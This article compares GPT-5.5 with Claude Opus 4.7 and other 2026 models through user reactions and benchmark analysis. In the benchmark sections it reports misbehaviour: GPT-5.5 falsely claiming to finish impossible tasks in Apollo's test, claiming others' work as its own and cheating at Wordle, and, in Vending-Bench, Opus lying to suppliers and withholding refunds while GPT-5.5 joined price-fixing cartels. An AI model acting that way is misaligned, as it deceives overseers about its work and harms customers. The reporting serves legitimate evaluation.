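Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "groundbreaking". Mollick wanted to know whether AI was still improving quickly, while Shumer wanted to know whether his working day had changed. GPT-5.5 could be a sign of rapid progress and still make little difference to his work. Shumer held both views. The AI Daily Brief summarized his post on X as saying that the model was a "massive leap forward" that wouldn't matter for 99% of use cases. He hadn't measured that percentage, and the share of hard tasks varies from person to person. At twice the price per token, GPT-5.5 was worth trying for a company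 whose programmers regularly got stuck on problems that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve, but not for a shop that used GPT-5.4 to write product descriptions.

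## Why did Zvi Mowshowitz say OpenAI was competitive with Anthropic again?

Mowshowitz published his own review in late April 2026, a few days after GPT-5.5's release, and included the comparison with Claude that he had found lacking in Mollick's. He concluded that GPT-5.5 was "now competitive" and wrote that it was the first non-Anthropic model since Claude Opus 4.5 that he had considered competitive for anything beyond narrow tasks such as web search. He put the gap between the two releases at about four months, but it was about five, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025.

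Mowshowitz was mainly reporting that he now split his own work between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. He didn't mean that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic. He recommended GPT-5.5 only for some purposes, and he noticed that nobody at OpenAI was introducing it as the world's most powerful model, even with Mythos Preview excluded.

"The first time" seems to conflict with Mowshowitz's March review, *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026). He said there that GPT-5.4 "puts OpenAI back in the game", and that he had found it quite useful to ask both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 his harder questions. Perhaps he valued GPT-5.4 as a second opinion, whereas GPT-5.5 could replace Claude for part of his work. He also hadn't yet written any code with GPT-5.4 when he reviewed it.

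Other observers disagreed about when OpenAI recovered. In Every's review of GPT-5.4, Dan Shipper already agreed that OpenAI was back, though he wouldn't have called that model the best available. But SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI's models had been worse than Anthropic's at nearly all agentic tasks (jobs in which a model acts in several steps) until GPT-5.5 came out. The recovery was probably more gradual than Mowshowitz's April verdict suggests.

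### Right answers and open-ended work

Mowshowitz's instinct was to use GPT-5.5 when he could specify a task well and only wanted the right answer. He used Opus 4.7 when he wasn't sure what he wanted, when he wanted a conversation, or when the job suited Claude Code.

His reply to Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, helps explain the rule. Brown argued that comparing models by a single number hadn't made sense since 2024, because a model's results depend on how much computation it uses. He thought people should look at intelligence per token or per dollar. Mowshowitz agreed that cost and speed matter, but he thought that some problems require a minimum level of ability, and that a model below it will fail however long it runs. For those problems, the user needs whichever model can solve them. When several answers would do, it matters more that the model understands what the user wants, and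 he preferred Claude for that.

Mowshowitz gave price little weight because he thought the price gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 was small and it wasn't obvious to him which model was cheaper per finished task.

Other people divided their work differently. Mowshowitz quoted Dean W. Ball, who writes about AI policy. Ball used GPT-5.5 in Codex for research code, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code for apps and small utilities, GPT-5.5 Pro and a Google model for research questions, and Claude Cowork for restructuring drafts and handling citations. Citations usually have a right answer, so by Mowshowitz's rule they should have gone to GPT-5.5. A software engineer who commented under the review used Codex and Claude Code daily and found them very close. The engineer preferred Codex for finding bugs in a proposed change and Claude Code for discussing exactly what to build, which fits the rule better.

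### The complaint about literal instructions

Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were positive, but many included the reservation that GPT-5.5 took instructions too literally. A user called bayes found it smart and fast in Codex, but said it missed obvious intentions that Claude would have inferred and took shortcuts even when told not to.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon partly agreed, writing that the model was "still mid at inferring intent" and followed instructions to an extremely literal degree. This counts for more than another customer's complaint, because employees don't usually concede a fault in a product their company has just launched. OpenAI had promised in its launch post that GPT-5.5 "understands what you're trying to do faster". That claim and bayes's criticism could both be true, because OpenAI was mainly comparing the model with its own earlier ones, while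 bayes was comparing it with Claude.

The clearest example comes from SemiAnalysis, whose staff asked GPT-5.5, in Codex, and Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard for one of the firm's data models, and gave both an existing dashboard as a reference. The reference had a homepage with links to all its tabs. Opus made an identical-looking homepage, but GPT-5.5 didn't make one. SemiAnalysis was sure GPT-5.5 would have copied the page if the prompt had asked for it.

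But GPT-5.5's first attempt at the dashboard had much more accurate data. Opus invented many of its numbers and put Nvidia's chips in charts meant to show Google's TPUs. For a firm that sells data, GPT-5.5's mistake was surely less serious, because a missing homepage is easy to spot and takes one more sentence to request, while somebody has to check the numbers against the source to find the wrong ones.

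The test covered a single task and used an older Claude model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had warned its customers that Opus 4.7 was more literal, so the same test with that model might have shown a smaller difference.

### Laziness is a different problem

Mowshowitz put these complaints under the heading "Lazy and Literal", but the two faults need different remedies. A user can deal with a literal model by writing fuller instructions, but that won't help much if the model doesn't follow the instructions it already has.

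David Fendrich had this problem with a brainstorming routine he had written. When he started it, GPT-5.5 ignored the routine and answered immediately, until he pointed this out. He was still impressed that the model had fixed a long-standing fault with his graphics drivers. Aashish Reddy thought GPT-5.5 was more intelligent than its predecessor but made silly mistakes on requests that looked simple, even with extended thinking on. When he asked for help cutting words from a text, the model might replace a phrase with another of the same length.

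One SemiAnalysis engineer thought GPT-5.5 was too conservative about changing code. This saved tokens but sometimes made the code wrong. The firm's staff learned to double-check the work whenever the output included the words "narrow fix". The developer at I Like Kill Nerds had praised the model for changing only what needed changing, and he may have been describing the same habit on a job where a small change was enough.

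In OpenAI's launch post, by contrast, Michael Truell, the chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, said that GPT-5.5 stayed on task for significantly longer than GPT-5.4 without stopping early. OpenAI chose that quotation, and Cursor offers OpenAI's models to its customers. Still, Truell and Reddy may both be right, because Truell was describing long, complex jobs rather than the quick ones Reddy had in mind, and the model could well work harder on requests that look difficult.

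Some subscribers also told Mowshowitz that GPT-5.5 used up their allowance faster than GPT-5.4, and he took this to contradict OpenAI's claim that it needed fewer tokens. Both could be true, though, if OpenAI deducts more of the allowance per token for a more expensive model. SemiAnalysis's preliminary data suggested that Codex was more token-efficient than Anthropic's Claude Code, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4.

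### Was the literalness deliberate?

The user sdmat thought GPT-5.5 had much more raw ability than its predecessor but less polish from the later phases of training. According to sdmat, the model could explain the perfect approach to a problem when asked, but often didn't come up with it when the problem arose during a task. Sdmat thought OpenAI had released the model slightly unfinished and expected the next version to fix the problem within a month or two.

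OpenAI's developer documentation, by contrast, listed the model's "literal and thorough" reading of prompts as an improvement, since a business can give specific instructions and expect the model to follow them. The company advised developers to define what counts as success and when the model should stop. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* added that prompts could often be shorter than before. It advised developers to describe the result they wanted and any constraints, then let the model choose how to get there, because old prompts that spelled out every step could make its answers mechanical.

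OpenAI wanted customers to be exact about the goal and flexible about the method. That is good advice for someone who knows the goal, but it doesn't help someone who is still working out what to ask for. Mowshowitz kept using Opus for that kind of work.

The trait was also older than GPT-5.5, so an unfinished new base model can't explain it. Several people quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* had made the same complaint about that model. One of them, Petr Baudis, said GPT-5.4 was still good at finding any way to misread his obvious request. Probably OpenAI's usual training produces fairly literal models and the company sees some advantage in that. sdmat may still be right that more training would have made GPT-5.5 better at using the knowledge it had.

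Some users prefer a literal model. The mathematician Daniel Litt replied to roon that he really liked this behaviour. He had once asked GPT-5.2, an older model, for "line-by-line" comments on a draft and received a comment on every line. He had noticed the trait less in GPT-5.4. Roon answered that it was a trade-off, because a model like this sometimes did nothing without a direct order, which would be a bad quality in an employee.

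Nathan Lambert had described the same trade-off in his newsletter Interconnects when he reviewed GPT-5.4. He thought Claude had an excellent sense of a user's intent in some areas, while GPT-5.4 just did what he told it. He saw these as two philosophies of how to build an agent, and thought Claude would probably appeal to newcomers and GPT-5.4 to experienced people who coordinate many agents at once. His reasoning seems sound, because someone running 20 agents can't watch each of them, and an agent that guesses at unstated wishes may do something its owner never wanted.

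Another user in Mowshowitz's collection proposed using both models, with Opus talking to the human and writing very explicit instructions for Codex. This should work if Opus understands the person correctly, because Codex will follow the instructions even if they are based on a misunderstanding.

### How SemiAnalysis changed its routine

The people quoted so far mostly gave impressions from a few days of use. SemiAnalysis and Every used both models in their work for longer, because OpenAI gave the firms early access.

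SemiAnalysis tested GPT-5.5 for a few weeks in OpenAI's pre-release trial for selected users. The firm joked in its report that it was famous for promoting Claude. Before GPT-5.5, nearly all its engineers had used only Claude for programming, apart from some third-party tools that ran on OpenAI's models. By 24 April, most were switching between Codex and Claude depending on the task and their preferred editor.

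Some of the engineers routinely used Claude to plan a new application or feature and build a rough first version, then moved to Codex to solve the hard part or fix the bugs. SemiAnalysis thought Codex was "smarter" on difficult, narrowly defined problems and Claude was better on open-ended projects that start from scratch, which is close to Mowshowitz's rule. One engineer liked that Codex gathered a lot of context before changing anything, whereas Opus 4.7 often started making changes after a quick look.

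SemiAnalysis gave up a strong habit to use GPT-5.5, which is fairly good evidence in the model's favour. However, the firm did not have early access to Opus 4.7. It ran its own benchmark tests, including the dashboard trial, against Opus 4.6, and had only the week after 16 April to try Opus 4.7. Its impressions of Opus 4.7 also suffered because the model had no "fast mode", a complaint that had little to do with quality. That option made Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, and many of the engineers would give up a little quality for the speed.

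Claude Code was also faulty for much of the spring. On 23 April Anthropic published an account of three bugs that, according to SemiAnalysis, had affected practically every Claude Code user. The first lasted from 4 March to 7 April, the second from 26 March to 10 April and the third from 16 to 20 April. Several SemiAnalysis engineers had independently noticed that Opus 4.6 seemed worse. The bugs overlapped with the weeks when SemiAnalysis was trying GPT-5.5, so they may account for part of Codex's advantage, which would make that part temporary. The third bug also affected Opus 4.7's first days on general release, when many people were forming their opinions of it.

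Missing features held Codex back. SemiAnalysis's engineers liked to start a session on a laptop and continue it on a phone, which Claude Code allowed but Codex did not. SemiAnalysis argued that customers care how Codex compares with Claude Code, not how GPT-5.5 compares with Opus 4.7.

OpenAI partly shaped the personality that people noticed in Codex. Mowshowitz reported that Codex's built-in instructions twice prohibited GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. One user had found the model's frequent use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" charming.

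### What Every found

Every's reviewers compared GPT-5.5 directly with Opus 4.7 and thought GPT-5.5 was much faster, steadier and easier to trust with everyday professional work. They preferred Opus for writing plans and for handling design and product details.

In its newsletter, Every called GPT-5.5 "best with structure", meaning it did well when given a plan, an existing system or frequent feedback. It beat Opus 4.7 at building dashboards, and Every's staff found it dependable for client documents and customer replies. Opus was still better at writing a whole program from one loose request. Every's findings agree with SemiAnalysis's, although the two firms do very different work.

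On Every's Senior Engineer Benchmark, where human senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s, GPT-5.5's best score was 62.5, nearly twice Opus 4.7's 33.5. But GPT-5.5 was following a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, so the result was the work of both companies' models. This gives some support to planning with Opus and carrying out the plan with GPT-5.5. It also suggests that the plan alone wasn't enough, because Opus could presumably write itself a good plan and still scored far lower.

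Every published verdicts from five staff members, three of whom made GPT-5.5 their default for at least their main kind of work. Besides Shipper, they were Katie Parrott, who had barely used ChatGPT for writing in almost a year, and Naveen Naidu, who used the model for a Mac app, a login system and draft replies to customers. Kieran Klaassen had doubts about its product design, saying the details were often good but the whole could "feel random". A model that needs structure would produce roughly that result if nobody gave it an overall design.

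Every had direct contact with OpenAI during the launch. Two OpenAI employees, Dominik Kundel and Romain Huet, appeared on its launch-day livestream, according to Every's *Model Wars* (2026). The same newsletter reported an argument between Naidu and his colleague Nityesh Agarwal, who preferred Claude and thought Claude Code's command-line version was better than Codex. Naidu found the Claude Code desktop app too buggy to use, and Agarwal admitted that he didn't use it either. Both had sensible reasons, but these were mostly about the products rather than the models.

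The AI Daily Brief had also written of an emerging consensus to plan with Opus and execute with GPT-5.5. Every and SemiAnalysis seem to have reached this advice separately, which makes it more credible than most of the advice that circulated about GPT-5.5. Still, its appearance in several newsletters that week might have made it look better tested than it was, since The AI Daily Brief was discussing Every's review and Mowshowitz was quoting SemiAnalysis's routine at length.

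### What a collection of posts can establish

Mowshowitz relied on other people's reactions because he didn't trust benchmarks to tell the best models apart. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, he argued that people have to use the models, collect reports from other users, and form an overall impression, even though the reports will conflict.

Users disagreed about GPT-5.5 in April. Rory Watts said that it understood his intent and gave him easily his best experience of daily work with an agent, while bayes found it poor at understanding intent. One user thought it cared more about truth than any leading model since Gemini 2.5, but the group AI Digest gave it that day's Wordle and saw it cheat instantly. Another user was confused because people on X were praising the model while colleagues were giving up on it and going back to GPT-5.4 or Claude Code.

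Collecting reactions like this is a good way to find faults that a single reviewer would miss. When people who like a model keep describing the same weakness, and an employee of the company agrees, the weakness is very probably real. Collected reactions can also support a reviewer who seemed to be alone in a criticism. For example, Shumer had found GPT-5.5 Pro less thorough than earlier Pro models, and sdmat separately thought it lacked the rigour and attention to detail of GPT-5.4 Pro.

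Readers can't tell from Mowshowitz's collection of posts how common a fault is. People post when something delights or annoys them, and seldom when a model does an ordinary job adequately. Mowshowitz also chose which posts to include, and most of them don't give the prompt, the effort setting or the number of attempts. If he quotes ten people who complain about literalness, the share of all users with that problem could be 5% or 50%. The posters had also read each other's posts, so some may have looked for a fault they had just heard about.

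### The poll of his followers

Mowshowitz also asked his followers on X which models they were using. They favoured Claude over GPT by roughly two to one, both for programming and for other work, and Gemini had "fallen off a cliff". He warned that his followers were presumably biased towards Claude, but thought the bias was consistent over time.

If he is right about the bias, the two-to-one ratio can't represent the market as a whole, but changes from one poll to the next could still be informative if the bias stays constant. The bias could change, though. A writer who recommends Claude for five months may attract readers who use Claude, and the people who answer a poll in the week of a big release may differ from those who answer in a quiet month.

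The poll did not show a trend toward OpenAI. Mowshowitz said the result was similar to the one he got just after GPT-5.4 was released, and equal numbers of people reported moving to Claude and to GPT. He found this notable because GPT-5.5 had just come out and Claude Code had been having trouble, both of which should have helped OpenAI.

He also thought the equal movement meant that GPT's share was probably somewhat higher than his other questions suggested. He didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a larger group would normally lose more people. If 200 followers used Claude and 100 used GPT, and a tenth of each group switched, 20 people would leave Claude and ten would leave GPT. Equal numbers would be more likely if the groups were closer in size. But they could also occur in this example if GPT's users were twice as likely to leave, and the poll results fit both explanations.

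GPT-5.4 apparently influenced his followers' choice of model more than GPT-5.5 did. In his March poll, 40% of those who chose GPT for programming said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. The two polls offered different options, so the comparison is rough, but it fits his March remark that OpenAI was back in the game better than his April claim that GPT-5.5 was the first competitive model since Opus 4.5.

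People may also have been slow to switch for practical reasons. A week after the release, Every's *Who Isn't Using GPT 5.5* (2026) reported that the company's staff were still enthusiastic, but that switching to Codex was hard for anyone who had built routines and connections to other software around Claude. Such a user could agree with Mowshowitz that GPT-5.5 was competitive and still answer "Claude" in his poll.

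## What did benchmarks show at launch, and why did they disagree?

GPT-5.5 did well on most of the benchmarks that appeared around its release, but whether it led depended on the test. The tables in OpenAI's launch post gave scores for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on 20 tests, counting different versions separately, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on 12.

The best-known attempt to combine such results is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 4.0, which the firm used from January to June 2026, averaged ten tests covering office work, customer service, programming, long documents, following instructions, factual knowledge and difficult science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm sorted the tests into four equally weighted categories (agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning). It runs the tests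 itself and prompts every model the same way, which removes one common source of disagreement.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported a score of 60 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had been tied at 57, but these scores are rounded. Mikhail Doroshenko's benchmark newsletter listed Opus 4.7 at 57.28, so GPT-5.5 led it by between 2.2 and 3.2 points.

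GPT-5.5 came first outright on only two of the ten tests, Terminal-Bench Hard (programming and other jobs on a command line) and GDPval-AA (office work). The firm credited OpenAI with five first places in its announcement, but one was on a test outside the index and two belonged to other OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 was second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on three tests, and it had the best average because it was near the top so often. The index is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.5 did well across many kinds of work than that it was the best model for any particular job.

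Some of the tests are also small. Terminal-Bench Hard had 44 tasks in this version, so a model that reliably solved one more gained 2.3 points on that test.

### What the extra points cost

OpenAI had told customers to judge GPT-5.5's price by the finished task, and the index allows a rough check. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4 but used about 40% fewer output tokens, so the whole set of tests cost about 20% more to run (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Customers needed a 50% reduction in tokens to break even.

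This compares the two models at xhigh. GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored the same as GPT-5.4 at xhigh and Opus 4.7 at max, its highest setting. It cost about $1,200 to test, compared with $4,800 for Opus. Artificial Analysis didn't give GPT-5.4's cost in its announcement, but it said that GPT-5.5 at xhigh was 30% cheaper than Opus at max. From that, I estimate about $3,400 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh and, dividing by 1.2, about $2,800 for GPT-5.4. Customers could apparently get GPT-5.4's results from GPT-5.5 at medium effort for less than half the money.

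The four-to-one saving over Opus slightly overstates GPT-5.5's advantage, because it compares GPT-5.5 at a middle setting with Opus at its most expensive one. Near the bottom of the range, GPT-5.5 at low effort roughly matched Opus with reasoning turned off for about half the cost ($500 against $1,000). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, the same as the April runner-up, for about $900, which made it the cheapest model at that level on this measure.

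### Knowing facts and admitting ignorance

GPT-5.5's most criticised result came from AA-Omniscience, another of the ten tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, that are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no search engine and is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

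In one sample question, the model must give the heating value of a type of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second AI model grades the response and would count 25 as partly correct, 28.0 as wrong, and an admission of uncertainty as no attempt.

Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these grades. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions the model gets fully right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a declined question counts as zero.

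GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate applies only to the questions that the model did not get right, which were 43 in every 100. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37, so its index is 57 − 37 = 20.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and Opus 4.7 at 26. Their hallucination rates were 49.87% and 36.18%, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With these two figures, anyone can work out how many questions each model got right. If *c* is the percentage correct and *h* is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

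index = *c* − *h*(100 − *c*), so *c* = (index + 100*h*) / (1 + *h*).

For Opus 4.7, this gives (26.17 + 36.18) / 1.3618, or about 46. The table below shows the results for all three models per 100 questions. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Index |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
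| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |

Opus 4.7 answered considerably fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but scored higher because it usually declined to answer instead of guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost as many correctly as GPT-5.5 and guessed far less often.

The order depends partly on the scoring rule, which deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. If the penalty were only half a point, GPT-5.5 would score about 39 and pass Opus at 36, though Gemini would still lead with 44. GPT-5.5 would overtake Gemini only if the penalty were roughly a tenth of a point. A penalty that small might be reasonable for someone who checks every answer anyway, but hardly for a lawyer or a doctor.

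OpenAI's models guessed a lot before GPT-5.5 too. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 gave fewer, 37, despite its higher hallucination rate. The rate can mislead because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the index, mostly through knowledge, and Artificial Analysis saw only a modest improvement in guessing.

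OpenAI ran a different check on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. It found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explained in the system card that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which gives it more chances to be wrong. Someone who relied on whole answers would therefore have noticed little of the improvement.

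Newer models do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and that of another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, is 4%. The new scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 20, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. But most models score lower on the new version, so the revision probably makes the progress since April look smaller than it was.

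### Claiming to have finished

A second worrying result came from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested a near-final version of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. One of Apollo's tests gives the model an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* put this finding next to the Omniscience result. They are similar in that the model should have admitted both times that it couldn't do something, but they matter to different people. A user who doubts a fact can look it up, but people who leave a model to work for seven hours, as some of GPT-5.5's admirers did, depend on its report of what it has done, at least until they run the code.

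Most ordinary tasks are possible, so the 29% does not estimate how often GPT-5.5 lied about ordinary work. On Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, the model did nothing deceptive. Its output also referred to the possibility of being in a test more often than its predecessors' output did, to at least a moderate degree in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4. Nobody knows how recognising a possible test affects the model's behaviour.

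Still, a fourfold increase from one model to the next is hard to dismiss. OpenAI found something similar when it replayed its employees' coding sessions with both models. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than GPT-5.4 overall, although nearly all the incidents were minor. In one recurring pattern, it treated existing work as its own.

### The command line and the code repository

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each clearly won one of two programming tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model uses a command line (a text interface for controlling a computer) to complete 89 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security. A task counts only if the result passes every automatic check. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 69.4%, a difference of about 12 tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects from GitHub. Opus scored 64.3% and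 GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, less than one point above GPT-5.4.

The type of task probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI published the Terminal-Bench score itself, but its choice of harness is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because GPT-5.5 also came first on Terminal-Bench Hard, an older, smaller set that Artificial Analysis runs with the same harness for every model. The scores of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, also suggest that the type of task matters. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos on Terminal-Bench (82.7% to 82%), but Mythos scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, 19 points more than GPT-5.5.

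It is less clear why Claude models are better at fixing GitHub issues. It may be because people often write issues in a hurry and leave things out, and reviewers had found Opus better at guessing what a person meant. None of these benchmarks tests that explanation.

OpenAI left SWE-Bench Pro out of the summary table at the top of its launch post and instead included Expert-SWE, an internal test of long programming tasks that take a human an estimated median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. SemiAnalysis suspected that OpenAI had played down SWE-Bench Pro because of GPT-5.5's weak result. Expert-SWE is of little use to a customer choosing between companies, since OpenAI gave no rival's score and outsiders can't run the test.

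### Two versions of the same office work

GDPval is OpenAI's collection of office tasks from 44 occupations. Models produce the kinds of files that professionals do, which VentureBeat listed as documents, slides, diagrams, spreadsheets and multimedia. OpenAI scores a model by the share of tasks on which its work beats or ties with a human professional's. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's tasks for its own version, GDPval-AA, but compares the models' work with that of other models. It converts the results into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins.

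| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | GDPval-AA (Elo) |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1785 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1674 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 1753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | about 1315 |

Both versions put GPT-5.5 first and Gemini last, but they rank the two models in between differently. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.7, while Artificial Analysis had Opus ahead by 79 points, which implies that Opus would win about 61% of comparisons between the two. GPT-5.5 led Opus by about 32 points, which implies a win rate of about 55%.

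The scoring rule alone could cause a reversal like this. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one model beats the human on 50 and ties on 35, while another wins on 65 and ties on 16. The first scores higher on wins plus ties, 85 to 81, but the second does clearly better work more often and would probably win if a judge compared the two directly. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-5.5 would fall slightly behind GPT-5.4 on GDPval if a tie counted as half a win.

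He also suspected that GDPval had little use left as a test, because once a model matches professionals more than 80% of the time, the remaining differences may be largely a matter of taste. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 82.3% supports this, since it was lower than the cheaper version's even though Pro used more computation.

The two versions also had different judges and harnesses. Artificial Analysis ran every model in its own harness, Stirrup, with the same tools, including a web browser. It used one of Google's Gemini models to judge the work without being told which model had produced it. The judge placed Google's own entry about 470 points behind GPT-5.5, so any bias towards Google can't have been large.

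In June, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a panel of three, raised the limit on the models' turns from 100 to 250, and set the rating of human experts at 1000. GPT-5.5 was then rated 1531, behind the newer Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638 and Claude Fable 5 at 1818 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its earlier rating of 1785 was on the old scale, so the drop doesn't mean the model had become worse.

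### Running a shop alone and against rivals

Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. When each model ran its business alone, GPT-5.5 came third, behind Opus 4.7 and about level with Opus 4.6. In the multiplayer version, where the models compete, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7.

Opus had lied to suppliers and refused customers their refunds in both versions, while Andon Labs described GPT-5.5's tactics as clean. Mowshowitz added that GPT-5.5 would join price-fixing cartels and sometimes lie about it when confronted. Andon Labs found that cheating was not why Opus won when playing alone. Refusing refunds gained it only about $424, far too little to explain the gap, and lying to suppliers led to worse deals than honest negotiation.

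The same company ran both versions, so the reversal probably comes from the competition. A shop with rivals has to respond to their prices, and a strategy that earns the most in a predictable market may be easy to undercut. Andon Labs' short account doesn't show which of GPT-5.5's decisions made the difference, and with only a few simulated businesses, the results could also differ by luck.

### Puzzles with and without instructions

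The widest gap between two of GPT-5.5's scores was on a pair of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are hard for AI systems. In one of them, ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, compared with 75.8% for Opus 4.7 and 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, it narrowly passed the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and cost $1.87 per task, compared with Deep Think's $13.62.

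On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of small video games without instructions. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must work out what its few possible actions do and what counts as winning. Unlike ARC-AGI-2, which supplies examples and asks for an answer, ARC-AGI-3 requires the model to decide what to try, remember what happened, and build on it over several levels.

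The scoring is also much harsher. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model's score for each level is the square of its efficiency:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as a good human player gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, though the foundation ends a level once the model has used five times the human number of actions. The foundation also caps the bonus for beating the human. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15, so a model that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck scores 6.7%.

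The foundation tested the models on 55 unpublished games. A model that completed only first levels, at human speed, would score 0.43% by doing so in three or four games and 0.18% by doing so in one or two. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is therefore equivalent to about two first levels, which the designers made easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds. Opus 4.6, an older model than either, had scored 0.50%. All of these models failed the benchmark, and the differences between their scores are almost no evidence of which was better.

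ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. Its staff used AI tools to search 160 replays for mistakes and then checked the findings by hand. In one game, where moves are mirrored, Opus 4.7 identified the mirroring almost at once and cleared the first level, but later produced false rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirroring, but its reasoning kept returning to whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to obtain this reasoning, so the replays may not exactly match the official attempts.

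Training on similar puzzles may also have raised GPT-5.5's score on the older test. The foundation suspects that AI companies have trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual colour numbering even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This evidence concerns Gemini, not GPT-5.5, but if OpenAI's training data included similar puzzles, the 85% overstates how well GPT-5.5 handles unfamiliar problems.

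### How ARC-AGI-3 fell

The near-zero scores lasted about five months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another called the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products can. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

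GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. It used a provider adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

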